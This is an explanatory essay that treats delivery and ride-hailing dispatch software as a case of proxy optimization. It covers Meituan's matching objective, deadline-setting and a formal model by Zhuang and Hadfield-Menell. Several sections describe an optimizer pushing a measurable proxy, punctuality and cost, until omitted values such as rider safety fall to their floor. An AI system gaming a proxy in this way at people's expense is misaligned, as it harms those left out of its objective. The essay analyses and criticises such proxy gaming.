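# Delivery and ride-hailing dispatch algorithms as a case of proxy optimization against people

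## Delivery apps, dispatch systems and proxy objectives

Food-delivery and ride-hailing platforms connect customers with people who carry meals or passengers. Meituan runs the largest delivery platform in China and DoorDash the largest in the United States, while Uber offers both services across much of the world. Each uses a dispatch system, the software that decides which worker gets which job, when and in what order. Engineers build this software to improve things they can measure, such as the minutes an order takes or the cost of delivering it. Riders (who deliver, usually by e-bike or motorcycle) and drivers (who carry passengers by car) have a stake in those numbers too, but they also want to get home uninjured and make a living. AI safety researchers study what happens when a machine optimizes a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and dispatch systems are an example that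 already directs millions of people.

### One order, from tap to doorstep

Suppose a customer in Shanghai opens an app at noon and orders noodles. Before she pays, the app shows her a predicted time, which is the platform's statistical estimate of when the food will arrive. She wants the noodles hot and delivered at the time shown. The restaurant wants the order picked up as soon as it is ready. The rider wants a safe trip that pays well for the time it takes. The platform wants the customer to order again and wants to spend as little as possible on each delivery. Once she has paid, the platform gives the rider a deadline, and the rider must deliver by then to avoid a penalty. This deadline may differ from both the predicted time and the time on the customer's screen.

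*Batching and Matching for Food Delivery in Dynamic Road Networks* (2020) divides what follows into four stretches. The software finds a rider (assignment), the rider travels to the restaurant (the first mile), the kitchen cooks and packs (preparation), and the rider takes the food to the door (the last mile). Cooking overlaps with the first two, so the times do not simply add up:

delivery time = max(assignment + first mile, preparation) + last mile

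Suppose assignment takes 2 minutes, the first mile 6, cooking 15 and the last mile 10. The order takes max(8, 15) + 10 = 25 minutes, and the rider spends 7 of them waiting at the counter. If the kitchen runs 5 minutes late, the order takes 30 minutes through no fault of the rider. The lost time can only be made up on the last mile, which gives the rider a reason to ride faster.

The software has the most options when it assigns orders to riders. It gives each pairing of order and rider a matching score for how well they suit each other and optimizes that score across the city, so the nearest rider does not always get the job. It can also bundle several orders into one trip for a single rider, and then it has to choose the sequence of stops. *A Four-stage Heuristic Algorithm for Solving On-demand Meal Delivery Routing Problem* (2022) describes its couriers as "crowd-sourced freelancers" who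 work shifts voluntarily. Once they receive instructions, though, they must take the bundles and follow the optimized route. The algorithm is meant to improve efficiency, meaning the number of orders a courier delivers per unit of time.

Platforms also predict the routes couriers will take. *MRGRP* (2025) describes a route predictor that its developers trained on 10 million real courier routes and ran at Meituan for more than a month. Adding its predictions to the arrival-time estimate reduced that estimate's average error by 14.61% on randomly chosen routes. A ride-hailing trip follows the same steps, except that there is no food to prepare. The software picks a driver, who goes to the passenger and takes them to their destination.

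### How large the industry is

China's delivery market is far larger than any other. *中物联2026即时物流报告* (勃潺, 2026), a news article on a Chinese logistics federation's annual report, gives 60.35 billion instant-delivery orders for 2025, or about 165 million a day. This was the first year above 60 billion, and the total includes goods of every kind as well as meals. Meituan has over 65% of the food-delivery market and had more than 7 million riders in 2025, according to *China Dominates This Food-Tech Industry, And It's Not Even Close* (Garland, 2026).

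DoorDash handled 993 million orders in the third quarter of 2026, or about 11 million a day. That was 28% more than a year earlier, according to a company filing cited in secwatch.observer's *DoorDash Q3 revenue rises 34% to $4.6B; agrees to buy Instacart* (2026). DoorDash says its riders, whom it calls Dashers, earned over $20 billion in 2025. In the European Union, about 43 million people work through apps, including cleaners and translators as well as riders (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

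At such volumes, even a modest improvement in dispatch is worth a lot. *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network*, a paper by Meituan's engineers, reports that the system the company introduced in 2019 has cut average delivery time by 20.96% and the distance a courier travels per order by 23.77%, and saves about $230 million a year. Riders also benefit from travelling less per order, as long as the platform doesn't use the saved time to tighten deadlines or make them carry more orders at once.

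### Who pays for a crash

Platforms commonly pay piece rates, with a fee for each completed delivery and nothing for the time between deliveries. Many also treat their riders as self-employed. When both apply, the rider bears much of the financial cost of an accident.

Employers usually bear part of the cost when a worker is injured, through sick pay or through insurance premiums that rise with claims. If a self-employed rider breaks a leg, the platform can send the next order to somebody else within seconds, while the rider goes without income until the leg heals and pays to repair the bike. Economists call this an externality, a cost of a decision that falls on someone other than the party making it. Piece rates also give riders a reason to hurry, and even to run red lights, without anyone at the platform telling them to, since a rider who saves five minutes can start the next paid trip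 five minutes sooner.

If riders hold out for higher pay because the job is dangerous, the platform pays for the risk after all. They can do this only if they can judge the risk and have other work to turn to. The evidence on pay is mixed. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 workers in Paris and Bordeaux in which riders earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the minimum wage, which makes a danger premium seem unlikely there. But Meituan's *2025 Annual Report* gives average monthly incomes of 6,949 to 10,201 yuan for riders who work at least 22 days a month and six hours a day, and the company ranks them among the top blue-collar earners.

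Some crash costs do reach the platform's accounts. Meituan manages riders through separate firms that it calls delivery partners, and it assesses those firms partly on their accident rates. It reports that commercial insurance covers every courier in the country during deliveries. It also takes part in a public injury-insurance pilot that had reached 17 provinces, municipalities and regions by the end of 2025 and covers over 16 million couriers. That is more than ride for Meituan in any one year, so the figure is presumably a running total. Insurance turns part of the cost of an injury into a business expense, to the extent that the platform pays the premiums. The rider still bears the pain and any lost earnings beyond the policy's limits.

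Workers' legal status matters less where lawmakers don't tie protections to employment. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations' labour agency, adopted Convention No. 193, which Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) describes as the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. The convention binds only the countries that ratify it. According to eTrade for all, it gives people outside an employment relationship rights that earlier conventions reserved for employees, including rights to occupational safety and health.

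### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

A proxy objective is a measurable target that someone optimizes in place of what people care about. The share of orders that arrive on time, for example, is a proxy for good service. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When nothing depends on the on-time rate, a manager can take a high rate as a sign that trips are going smoothly. But once a rider's pay depends on it, the rider can raise it by speeding or by tapping "delivered" from the lobby, so the manager learns much less from it.

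That warning applies to measures in general. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines more specifically when optimizing an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

The model has a "human" who wants things and a "robot" that can change the world. The state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the human's utility U(s) increases with each one. For dispatch, the attributes could be punctuality, low cost, rider safety and rider rest. They cannot all increase without limit, so every state must satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each attribute. Each improvement therefore uses some of a shared resource, which here is mostly riders' time. Each attribute also has a minimum value, bᵢ. The human gives the robot a proxy utility that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the robot changes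 the state step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The same numbers can be applied to dispatch. In this version, punctuality and low cost start at 2 each, and safety and rest at 6 each, so utility is 16 and the sum of squares is 80. A system that optimizes only a proxy, the sum of punctuality and low cost, might first reach a state with all four attributes at 5. Utility is then 20, the most the limit allows, and anyone who checked at that moment would call the system a success. But the proxy is only 10, and the system keeps raising it until punctuality and low cost are at about 7.1 each and safety and rest are at zero. The proxy and total utility are then both about 14.1, which leaves utility below its starting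 value of 16.

The first theorem generalizes the end of that story. If the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If safety were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed budget to raise punctuality, and get a better proxy score, so the process would not have settled.

The second theorem concerns how bad things get. Pick any level of utility u, as low as you like. Optimizing the proxy will push utility down to that level or below it if two conditions hold. At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. And for every u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, since each further minute of punctuality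 is worth less to the human or costs more of the budget. (In the example with squares the damage stops at 14.1, because pushing safety below zero would free no more budget.)

Dispatch fits the model's floor, since a fatal crash is about as low as a rider's safety can fall. The shared budget fits less well, because Meituan's shorter routes saved both time and distance. That is possible when a system starts out wasteful, and the model allows for such early gains. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the robot pursues it to the limit, whereas platform engineers can retune their software and riders can quit.

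Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two repairs. In the first, the robot must keep every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do when nobody has a full list of those attributes. In the second, the human revises the proxy at regular intervals. With no further assumptions, the best guarantee comes from switching the robot off at once, because it might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. The outlook improves if the robot wastes nothing, the human always includes in the proxy the attributes that matter most at the margin, and the robot moves slowly compared with the human's checks. Each round then leaves the human better off, until the marginal values even out. These conditions are demanding for a dispatch system, because they require someone who monitors rider safety and has the power to change the objective.

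### Two readings of the case

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has one human, whose utility covers everything that matters. Delivering a bowl of noodles involves at least four parties, and they leave combining several people's preferences to future work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned when its reward function differs from the "true welfare of relevant humans", so whether a dispatch system is misaligned depends on whether riders count as relevant.

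Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on others, and socially aligned if it pursues society's goals, taking into account everyone it affects. In their example of a direct failure, a developer who wants to screen résumés without racial bias leaves race out of the data, but the system picks up the bias again from names and addresses. In their example of a social failure, a developer's recommender maximizes engagement, as he intended, and he does not change it when he learns that it polarizes the public.

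Dispatch could be a direct failure or a social one. It is a direct failure if the proxy harms the platform itself. Meituan writes that a stable courier workforce underpins the reliability of its deliveries, so if its software wears riders out and they leave, the company has damaged something it needs because the objective left it out. It is a social failure if the software serves the platform well but harms people the objective never included. This could happen if new riders are easy to find and injured riders bear most of the cost of their injuries. Korinek and Balwit look to more robust implementation for direct failures and to governance for social ones.

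The most direct evidence of whether an objective was a mistake is its effect on the platform's profits. If a platform relaxes its deadlines and makes more money because fewer riders quit and fewer file claims, the old objective was a mistake by the platform's own standards. If it loses customers to a faster rival, the old objective was serving its interests. A change in the law can also be a test. If a government makes platforms pay for crashes and a company promptly makes its software safer, its engineers could have accounted for safety all along, but the company had lacked a reason to do so.

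Timing is harder to interpret. A platform that loosens its deadlines only after outside pressure, such as the Chinese magazine *Renwu*'s 2020 investigation of delivery riders, may have known about the harm and waited, or may have learned of it from the magazine. Internal records would show which, especially accident figures that managers had seen before the story ran. The answer may also differ from one harm to another. The platform loses something when exhaustion drives experienced riders away, but it may lose very little when a rider breaks a wrist if ten others are waiting for the order.

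## How orders are assigned to riders and what the matching score leaves out

If a dispatch system ignores rider safety, the omission should show up in its objective, the formula that the software is designed to minimize. Yile Liang and colleagues at Meituan and Tsinghua University published part of Meituan's objective in the 2024 paper that reported shorter trips and lower costs. The paper explains how the software scores orders and riders, and gives the formula in an appendix.

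Meituan first used human dispatchers. Its first automatic system assigned orders one at a time. This became too slow as volumes grew, and service got worse. The next version handled each area's orders in batches. The current one, in use since 2019, assigns orders across a whole city at once.

### The 30-second cycle

Every 30 seconds the software lists a city's new orders and available riders. It must match them in less than ten seconds, because the riders' positions soon go out of date.

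The dispatch software first predicts the sequence of pickups and drop-offs each candidate rider would follow with the new order added. It makes a first guess by inserting stops in order of estimated arrival time, then moves late stops forward and early stops back to see whether the route improves. This takes about 10 milliseconds and finds the best possible route in 97% of cases. Around lunchtime, the software does this more than 48 million times a minute.

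The engineers used to define the best route by a hand-written mix of distance and lateness, but riders often went a different way, so the engineers now learn the mix from past trips. They give each route r a penalty g(r), a weighted sum of features such as distance, time, complexity and the rider's own preferences. They assume that a rider picks route r with probability proportional to e^(−g(r)), and they adjust the weights until the routes riders took come out as the most likely. This technique, called inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people want from what they do. But riders formed their habits while working to deadlines, and they might choose differently with more time.

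The software then calculates the matching scores and looks for the set of assignments with the best total for the city.

### What goes into the score

Liang and colleagues give two examples of the score's components. A time score measures how far past the promised time the order would arrive, and a distance score measures how many extra kilometres the rider would travel by taking it.

Platforms have a commercial reason to count lateness. *Faster Deliveries and Smarter Order Assignments for an On-Demand Meal Delivery Platform*, Peking University HSBC Business School's summary of a research talk, describes two months of transactions in Hangzhou in 2015. In that data, late deliveries reduced customers' future orders much more than early deliveries increased them.

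Kitchens are unpredictable, so the software simulates many possible cooking times and scores each outcome. It then combines two averages:

f = (1 − α) · fᵉ + α · fʳ

Here fᵉ is the average over all the simulations, fʳ is the average over the worst of them, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the system is. The software picks a new α every half hour, based on results such as the on-time rate and the distance travelled. It tends to be more cautious at lunchtime and in extreme weather. The engineers call this risk management, meaning the risk of late food. The calculation doesn't account for wet roads, though the extra caution may still help a rider in a storm if it leads the software to assign fewer orders at once.

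The full objective adds everything up:

minimize Σₒ ηₒ Σ_w Σ_r f(o, w, r) · x(w, r)

In this formula, o is an objective (such as punctuality), w is a group of one or more orders, and r is a rider. The score f(o, w, r) measures how badly rider r would do on objective o with group w. Each objective has a weight ηₒ. The software chooses x(w, r), which is 1 if the rider gets the group and 0 otherwise. The only constraint is that every order must go to exactly one rider.

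### Weights that change during the day

Ideally the software would optimize the whole day at once, since giving a rider an order at noon affects who is free at 12:20. Nobody can predict the day that well, so the software solves each round separately and uses the weights to steer towards longer-term targets. The target Uₒ for each objective is the average of past results for the same city and time of day, plus an offset. After each round the software measures the gap δₒ between the target and the result, and updates the weight:

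next ηₒ = γ · max(δₒ, 0) + (1 − γ) · current ηₒ

An objective that falls short of its target gains weight, and γ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly. (This formula treats higher values as better while the main objective is a minimization, and the engineers don't spell out the conversion.)

An objective that keeps meeting its target loses weight. If γ were 0.1, its weight would fall by almost 90% in ten minutes, or 20 rounds. The company sets its priorities through the offsets, because a larger offset makes a target harder to reach and keeps that objective's weight higher. If Meituan added an objective for rider safety in the same way, past averages would set its starting target, so the conditions riders put up with last year would count as normal until somebody chose a stricter offset.

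### Three orders and two riders

At the noon peak, a bundle sometimes holds as many as five orders. A bundle's score differs from the sum of its orders' scores. Two meals going from one restaurant to the same building take barely more riding than one, so the distance score for the pair is much better than the sum. The time score can be worse than the sum, since a third order may make the first two late.

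The software therefore has to score each bundle separately, but there are too many to score them all. Liang and colleagues estimate that matching N orders one-to-one involves on the order of N² decision variables, while bundles of five involve N⁶. For 1,000 orders, that is a million variables in the first case and a billion billion in the second. The software therefore scores only promising bundles, some of which come from a neural network trained on combinations that experienced riders put together.

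An example with invented numbers shows how much the assignment depends on the weights. Li is close to three orders, A, B and C, while Wang is further away. If Li carried each order on a separate trip, he would ride 2, 2 and 2.5 km and deliver everything on time. If he carried all three together, he would ride 4 km but be 2 minutes late, and he would have to save 3 minutes by riding faster than is safe ("hurry" in the table). The alternative is to give C to Wang. In this example, every other way of dividing the orders scores much worse.

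| | Li takes A, B and C | Li takes A and B, Wang takes C |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes late | 2 | 0 |
| Kilometres | 4 | 5.5 |
| Minutes of hurry | 3 | 0 |
| Score with weights of 1 on lateness and 2 on distance | **10** | 11 |
| Same, plus a weight of 1 on hurry | 13 | **11** |
| Same, but with the distance weight raised to 4 | **21** | 22 |

The software chooses the assignment with the lower score. If the score includes only lateness and distance, Li gets all three orders. The software has to score the bundle as a whole because adding up his scores for three separate trips would give 13 instead of 10. If the score also includes hurry, even at a modest weight, order C goes to Wang. But if riders are covering more distance than the target at lunchtime and the software doubles the weight on distance, Li gets all three orders again, even though the weight on hurry hasn't changed.

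### What the gains consist of

Liang and colleagues report that delivery time and distance fell between 2019 and 2022. The average delivery distance fell by 23.77%, from about 2 km to 1.5 km, and riders' waiting time at restaurants fell by 16%. The annual savings came out of payments to couriers and amount to roughly $640,000 a day, or about one cent per order at 60 million orders a day.

These are before-and-after figures, and Meituan's peak-season order volume doubled over the same period. More orders means orders closer together, which shortens trips under almost any sensible algorithm, so growth probably accounts for some of the improvement. The engineers also ran A/B tests, which are better evidence of the software's effect because they compare two versions over the same period. Adaptive weights, tested in five cities for at least two weeks each, raised the on-time rate by 0.33 percentage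 points and cut distance by 0.92%. Adjusting the level of caution, tested in nine cities, raised the on-time rate by 0.27 points and cut distance by 1.20%. Each gain is small next to the before-and-after figures, though several such upgrades could add up to a lot.

Another reported gain is that the number of orders a full-time courier delivers in a day rose by 109.63%. If that courier's distance per order fell by the average amount, he rode about 60% further each day in 2022 than in 2019 (2.096 × 0.762 ≈ 1.60). His exposure to traffic depends on that daily total, but the distance score counts only the extra kilometres for each assignment. He may well have earned more, but Liang and colleagues don't report what happened to daily pay.

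### Which rider interests count

Early in the paper, the engineers write that couriers want enough orders to earn decent wages "in a safe and stable environment". When they describe the goals the score has to balance, they repeat the part about orders and wages but leave out the safe environment.

A few of the terms described serve riders. The distance score spares them unnecessary riding, the route model takes their preferences into account, and a load limit caps how much they carry. The published scores have no term for crash risk, riding speed or fatigue. Fewer kilometres per order will often reduce fatigue, but the scores don't account for how long a rider has already been on the road.

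Meituan could have a safety term it hasn't published. Liang and colleagues don't give the full list of objectives, the values of the weights or the size of the offsets, and they report no crash figures. The company's public explanation in 2021 is consistent with the paper, though. According to Pandaily's *Meituan Unveils Algorithm Rules for Food Delivery Order Allocation*, an executive said the system looks for the best combination of rider availability, time and distance.

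Alibaba's grocery chain 盒马 (Hema) says in an official statement that riders' workload is one of the factors in each assignment, that new riders will get easier deliveries, and that the shortest possible time is not its goal. But the statement includes no formula or weights, so a rider can't tell how much workload counts when it conflicts with distance.

Meituan can change its software's objective quickly. During Covid outbreaks, when orders surged and riders were scarce, it switched the goal from delivering orders on time to completing them. It also stopped allowing what the engineers call "irresponsible refusals" by couriers, so riders had more time but less freedom to refuse orders. If the objective lacks a rider-safety term, this is unlikely to be because it is hard to edit.

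Much recent research has the same priorities as the platforms. *When to Match* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a rule for how long to hold orders before assigning them. The rule weighs the drawbacks of waiting against those of a poor match, and it cut average delay by 14.5% in a food-delivery experiment. *Data-Driven Optimization for Meal Delivery* reports a 12% cost reduction in a simulation built on Meituan's data, mostly from postponing assignments strategically. In the same simulation, having 10% more couriers available helped more than improving the algorithm alone. This also matters for riders, because a platform short of couriers has fewer ways to avoid overloading the ones it has.

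### Models that put riders in the objective

Some researchers have tried to build riders' interests into dispatch, but most have chosen to measure something easier to count than injuries.

In *Labor-right Protecting Dispatch of Meal Delivery Platforms*, Weng and Yu (2021) design dispatch to reduce the time riders spend waiting at restaurants. They reason that a rider who waits less has more time to make the delivery and less need to speed. They model one restaurant with two queues, one for orders still to be cooked and one for finished orders awaiting riders. If riders arrive before the food is ready, they wait instead. The platform minimizes riders' average wait while keeping customers' average extra wait below a limit T*.

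When the restaurant shares no data, the platform has two choices to make. It sets the rate λ at which it sends riders, relative to the rate at which orders arrive, and the largest number d that it allows to wait at once. With ρ = 1/λ, the averages are:

customers' extra wait = ρ^(d+1) / (1 − ρ)

riders' wait = d − (ρ − ρ^(d+1)) / (1 − ρ)

The unit of time is the average gap between orders. If T* is 0.1, one of the values Weng and Yu use, and the platform sends riders at 1.2 times the order rate, it must let up to 22 riders queue to keep its promise to customers, and they wait about 17 units on average. At 1.5 times the order rate, the queue refills faster, so a limit of 8 riders is enough and the average wait falls to about 6 units. For a restaurant with an order every two minutes, the wait falls from 34 minutes to 12, and customers are served about equally well. In Weng and Yu's simulations,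 good settings cut riders' waiting by up to a factor of four.

They also prove that, for a given supply of riders, the platform can't bring both customers' extra wait and riders' wait close to zero. It can do better if the restaurant tells it how many finished orders are on the counter. In one simulation, this halved customers' waiting without making riders wait longer.

The model assumes that riders appear as soon as the platform summons them and take one order each. It doesn't include roads, so it can't show whether less waiting leads to safer riding. A platform could also shorten the deadline by as much time as it saves. Reducing the waiting does seem feasible in practice. Pandaily describes a Meituan pilot of "after-meal scheduling", which changed the timing of dispatch to reduce waiting and cut average waits by 51% at 32 restaurants in Nanchang.

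Leng's (2022) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Multi-objective Optimization of Takeaway Order Allocation based on NSGA-II Algorithm*, comes closer to accounting for safety. Leng argues that the accident rate can't be used directly as an objective and uses average riding speed instead. Leng then looks for assignments that minimize both speed and minutes per order. These goals conflict, so the result is a Pareto frontier, the set of assignments where improving one goal would worsen the other.

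On public test data from the American platform Grubhub, with 1,606 orders and 212 couriers, Leng puts the best balance at a speed of 300 metres a minute (18 km/h) when couriers can carry bundles. An order then takes 37.9 minutes on average. Without bundles, orders take 42.4 minutes even at 30 km/h, which is above China's e-bike limit of 25 km/h. Bundling can therefore give couriers more time, even though it looks like extra work, if the platform lets them keep the minutes saved. The advantage depends on density. Bundling saved about 20 minutes per order in a crowded area, but in a quiet area the saving disappeared around the balance point.

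Leng's "best balance" comes from the shape of the curve and doesn't account for how severe injuries are. The simulation treats speed as something the system sets, but riders choose it under pressure from deadlines and pay. Some of the thesis's evidence linking speed to crashes comes from cars on fast roads, which may be a poor guide to e-bikes in city traffic.

Fatigue gets less attention. *Multi-Objective Optimization for Order Assignment in Food Delivery Industry* allows for workers' performance to improve with practice but also to deteriorate, and it balances workloads as well as considering cost. *外卖智能派单的多主体利益协调机理研究*, a Chinese study of how dispatch can reconcile the parties' interests, proposes adding riders' waiting and empty riding to the objectives because this would make riders more efficient. Even this proposal therefore treats riders' time partly as an input to the delivery service.

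In *Balancing service quality and riders' welfare in on-demand delivery order dispatching*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) propose a system that lets a rider hand back an order when the kitchen runs late. The platform then offers other riders varying incentives to take it. The model also includes a measure of equity between riders. In simulations based on a new town in Shanghai, the exchange made scheduling more flexible and, with equity taken into account, generous payments reduced the platform's total costs. If that held in a real city, the platform would recover some of the cost of treating riders better. But the result depends on how the model's riders respond to incentives.

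Meituan already runs a simpler version of this exchange. Riders can ask to pass an order on, and the software also proposes swaps, which both riders must accept. About 1% of orders changed hands this way in June 2022, according to Liang and colleagues. The software proposes the swaps that most improve delivery efficiency, so a rider's exhaustion would not trigger one by itself.

### Penalties and limits

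A designer who wants to protect riders can add a penalty for harm or set a limit on it. With a penalty, the software minimizes cost + λ · harm, where λ is now the weight given to each unit of harm. With a limit, known as a constraint, it minimizes cost among assignments whose harm stays below that limit.

In simple problems with diminishing returns, a limit and a penalty are interchangeable, since for any limit some penalty leads to the same choice, but dispatch is messier. In the example with Li and Wang, a penalty on hurry protected Li until the weight on distance went up. A rule that no rider may have to hurry would have sent C to Wang in both cases. A penalty is most likely to be outweighed during the lunchtime rush, when riders are under the most pressure.

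Penalties can also miss good compromises, because orders are indivisible. Suppose three possible assignments have scores of 10, 13 and 14, where lower is better, and require 4, 2 and 0 minutes of hurry. No per-minute penalty on hurry will select the middle one, because the first beats it when the penalty is below 1.5 and the third beats it when the penalty is above 0.5. A limit of 2 minutes selects the middle one by ruling out the first.

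A serious drawback of constraints is that sometimes no assignment satisfies them. Meituan's published formula requires every order to have a rider, so if all the nearby riders are at their limit, the platform must hold the order back, promise a later time, turn the customer away or find more riders. Limits can also be crude. Under a cap on orders per trip, three meals for one office building count the same as three meals for opposite ends of town.

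It also matters whose interests the constraint protects. Weng and Yu set out to protect riders, but their method guarantees a limit for customers and does the best it can for riders within that limit. Cao and colleagues handle equity with an ε-constraint, in which the software optimizes one goal while holding the other within a threshold, ε. By varying ε, a designer can see how much each gain in fairness worsens the other goal before choosing a threshold.

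*Reducing Traffic Incidents in Meal Deliveries*, by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, models a fine that the platform pays for each crash. A trip of distance x at safe speed s takes x/s minutes, and a rider who finishes it in only t minutes has a 1 − st/x chance of crashing. In the model, raising the platform's fine always reduces the risk, whereas fining riders can increase it. In one version of the model, however, the formulas imply that fines on riders increase the risk only on trips where a crash is already more likely than not, and no real delivery is that dangerous. The formula also makes the risk rise very steeply with speed, so that a rider who does a 20-minute trip in 18 minutes would have a 10% chance of crashing.

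Crashes are rare, which makes them hard to optimize. Meituan tested its reassignment feature on about 5% of national orders for two weeks, roughly 42 million orders. Suppose it ran a test of the same size, with half the orders on its current dispatch software and half on a safer version, and that one order in 100,000 ends in a crash under the current version. The current version would have about 210 crashes. If the new one were 10% safer, it would have about 189. But chance alone would typically make the two counts differ by about 20, so the engineers couldn't tell whether the change had worked. The same test would clearly detect a 0.33-point rise in the on-time rate. Engineers who keep the changes that produce a measurable gain will therefore steadily improve punctuality, even if they care just as much about crashes.

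A crash is also difficult to trace back to a decision. A rider who falls at 1:15 may have been hurrying because of a bundle assigned at 12:30 and a slow kitchen at 12:40. The software made dozens of further rounds of assignments before the fall. Riders also may not report minor falls.

A more practical approach is to use a measure that is available for every trip and plausibly linked to crashes, such as the speed a rider would need to meet every deadline. Meituan's software already does most of the work this requires, since it predicts routes and simulates slow kitchens. It could calculate the required speed in each simulation and reject any assignment that would too often force a rider above, say, 20 km/h. Required speed is still a proxy, and limiting it would not stop riders from speeding to fit in more deliveries. It also depends on the deadline, so a platform could satisfy the rule by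 giving riders either fewer orders or more time.

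## How delivery deadlines are set and why they shortened

The time a rider gets for an order usually starts as a prediction based on how long earlier riders took. In China, deadlines got much shorter between 2016 and 2019. Some researchers think riders unintentionally helped shorten them, because each rushed trip went into the records as evidence that a fast trip was possible.

### Learning a time from past trips

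Handheld devices record couriers' locations and when they accept and finish each order. *A Survey on Service Route and Time Prediction in Instant Delivery* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) explains how models use these records to predict when a courier will arrive. Typical inputs are the distance to each stop, the type of area it is in, the courier's history and the time left before the delivery window closes. A model that includes the time left can learn how couriers behave when hurried, as well as how long the trip takes. The grocery chain 盒马 also accounts for the number of boxes a rider is carrying, the weather and road conditions.

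Similar trips take different amounts of time, so whoever builds the model has to decide whether it is worse to guess too short or too long. The pinball loss is a simple way to express that choice. For an estimate q and an actual time y, the penalty is:

τ · (y − q) if the order arrives later than estimated

(1 − τ) · (q − y) if it arrives earlier

The weight τ is between 0 and 1, and training finds the estimate q with the lowest total penalty. Raising q by a minute adds 1 − τ to the penalty for every trip that finished before q and subtracts τ for every trip that finished after it. These changes cancel out when a share τ of trips finish by q. With τ = 0.9, nine trips in ten finish by the estimated time.

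Suppose nine past trips took 22, 24, 25, 27, 28, 30, 34, 38 and 45 minutes. If late and early minutes count equally (τ = 0.5), the estimate is the median, 28 minutes. If a late minute counts three times as much as an early one (τ = 0.75), the estimate rises to 34. If an early minute counts three times as much as a late one (τ = 0.25), it falls to 25. If the platform uses the estimate as a deadline, the choice of weight alone can change the time riders get by nine minutes.

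Uber has used a more elaborate version of this idea, described in *DeeprETA* (Hu, Binaykiya and colleagues, 2022), to predict arrival times for four-wheeled vehicles. A routing engine first added up the expected time for each stretch of road. A neural network trained on about 1.4 billion requests then predicted how much the actual time would differ from that sum, for example because the driver had to look for parking.

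The network's loss function grows with the square of the error up to a threshold δ and linearly beyond it, so a few trips with very large errors don't dominate the training. It then multiplies the penalty by ω if the vehicle arrives early and by 1 − ω if it arrives late. Setting ω to 0.25 would make lateness count three times as much as earliness, which lengthens the estimate. Hu and colleagues point out that a fare calculation needs the average time, while the time shown to a customer may need to be long enough that most trips finish within it.

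This model predicted arrival times and did not set deadlines for drivers. Uber retrained it every week on actual arrival times, so any change in how fast people drove would soon show up in the estimates.

### From a prediction to a deadline

In September 2021, Meituan explained part of how it set delivery times. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the company calculated four delivery times for each order and used the longest. A machine-learning model produced the first from the order's details and local supply and demand. Meituan called the other three "protection times". One accounted for the city's geography, traffic and pandemic controls, another added up how long each step of a delivery typically takes, and the last depended mainly on distance.

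scheduled time = max(model, city, steps, distance)

If the four came out at 27, 25, 31 and 29 minutes, the scheduled time would be 31. A model estimate that was too short therefore couldn't bring the scheduled time below the longest of the other three. How much this protected riders depends on how Meituan calculated the protection times. If it based the typical length of each step on recent trips, that figure would also fall as riders hurried. A distance-based time with a fixed speed would not fall, but Caixin gives no speeds or formulas. Meituan said it was also working on adding time for storms, holiday surges and slow restaurants, and on showing customers a range of times instead of an exact minute.

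The end of a trip is especially hard to predict. Hai Wang and Hao Sun, two academics writing in Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020), note that the main inputs for estimating handover time were the address, its coordinates, the area and the city. A model with only those inputs can't account for a full lift. Wang and Sun suggest using the phone's motion sensors to distinguish riding from walking or waiting, which would give better data on handover times. They also suggest a grace period, so that an order counts as late only if it arrives more than a set number of minutes after the predicted time.

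### What *Renwu* found

On 8 September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", which Chuang (2020) translated into English. Lai Youxuan, who wrote the article, and her colleagues spent about six months on the reporting. They were in contact with nearly 30 riders, whose names they changed, and also spoke to station managers, traffic police and sociologists. The platforms' algorithm teams refused to discuss the software. Riders with complaints may have been more willing to talk, so the article can't show how common each problem was. But riders for both Meituan and its main rival, Ele.me, told similar stories in cities far apart.

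The most detailed figures come from Jin Zhuangzhuang, who managed a Meituan delivery station for three years. He remembered the platform sending stations three notices to speed up. The longest time allowed for a 3 km delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. An Ele.me rider in Beijing noticed in October 2019 that his shortest limit for 2 km had dropped from 32 minutes to 30. A Meituan rider in Chongqing saw his limit fall from 50 minutes to 35 for similar distances. Across the industry, the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than three years earlier.

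Jin's numbers come from one man's memory, but they are useful because they are all for the same distance. The industry average could have fallen just because customers were ordering from closer restaurants.

Some deadlines were unrealistic because the route was wrong. One rider complained that the app had shown a trip as 5 km when he had to ride 7 km. At China's e-bike limit of 25 km/h, 5 km takes 12 minutes, and covering 7 km in that time would require 35 km/h. A rider in Guizhou provided a screenshot of a route that ran against traffic for nearly 2 km. He said the app also sent riders over footbridges closed to e-bikes, and sometimes through walls. A video blogger who spent a few days riding for Meituan found that the app gave her walking directions and calculated her delivery time from them.

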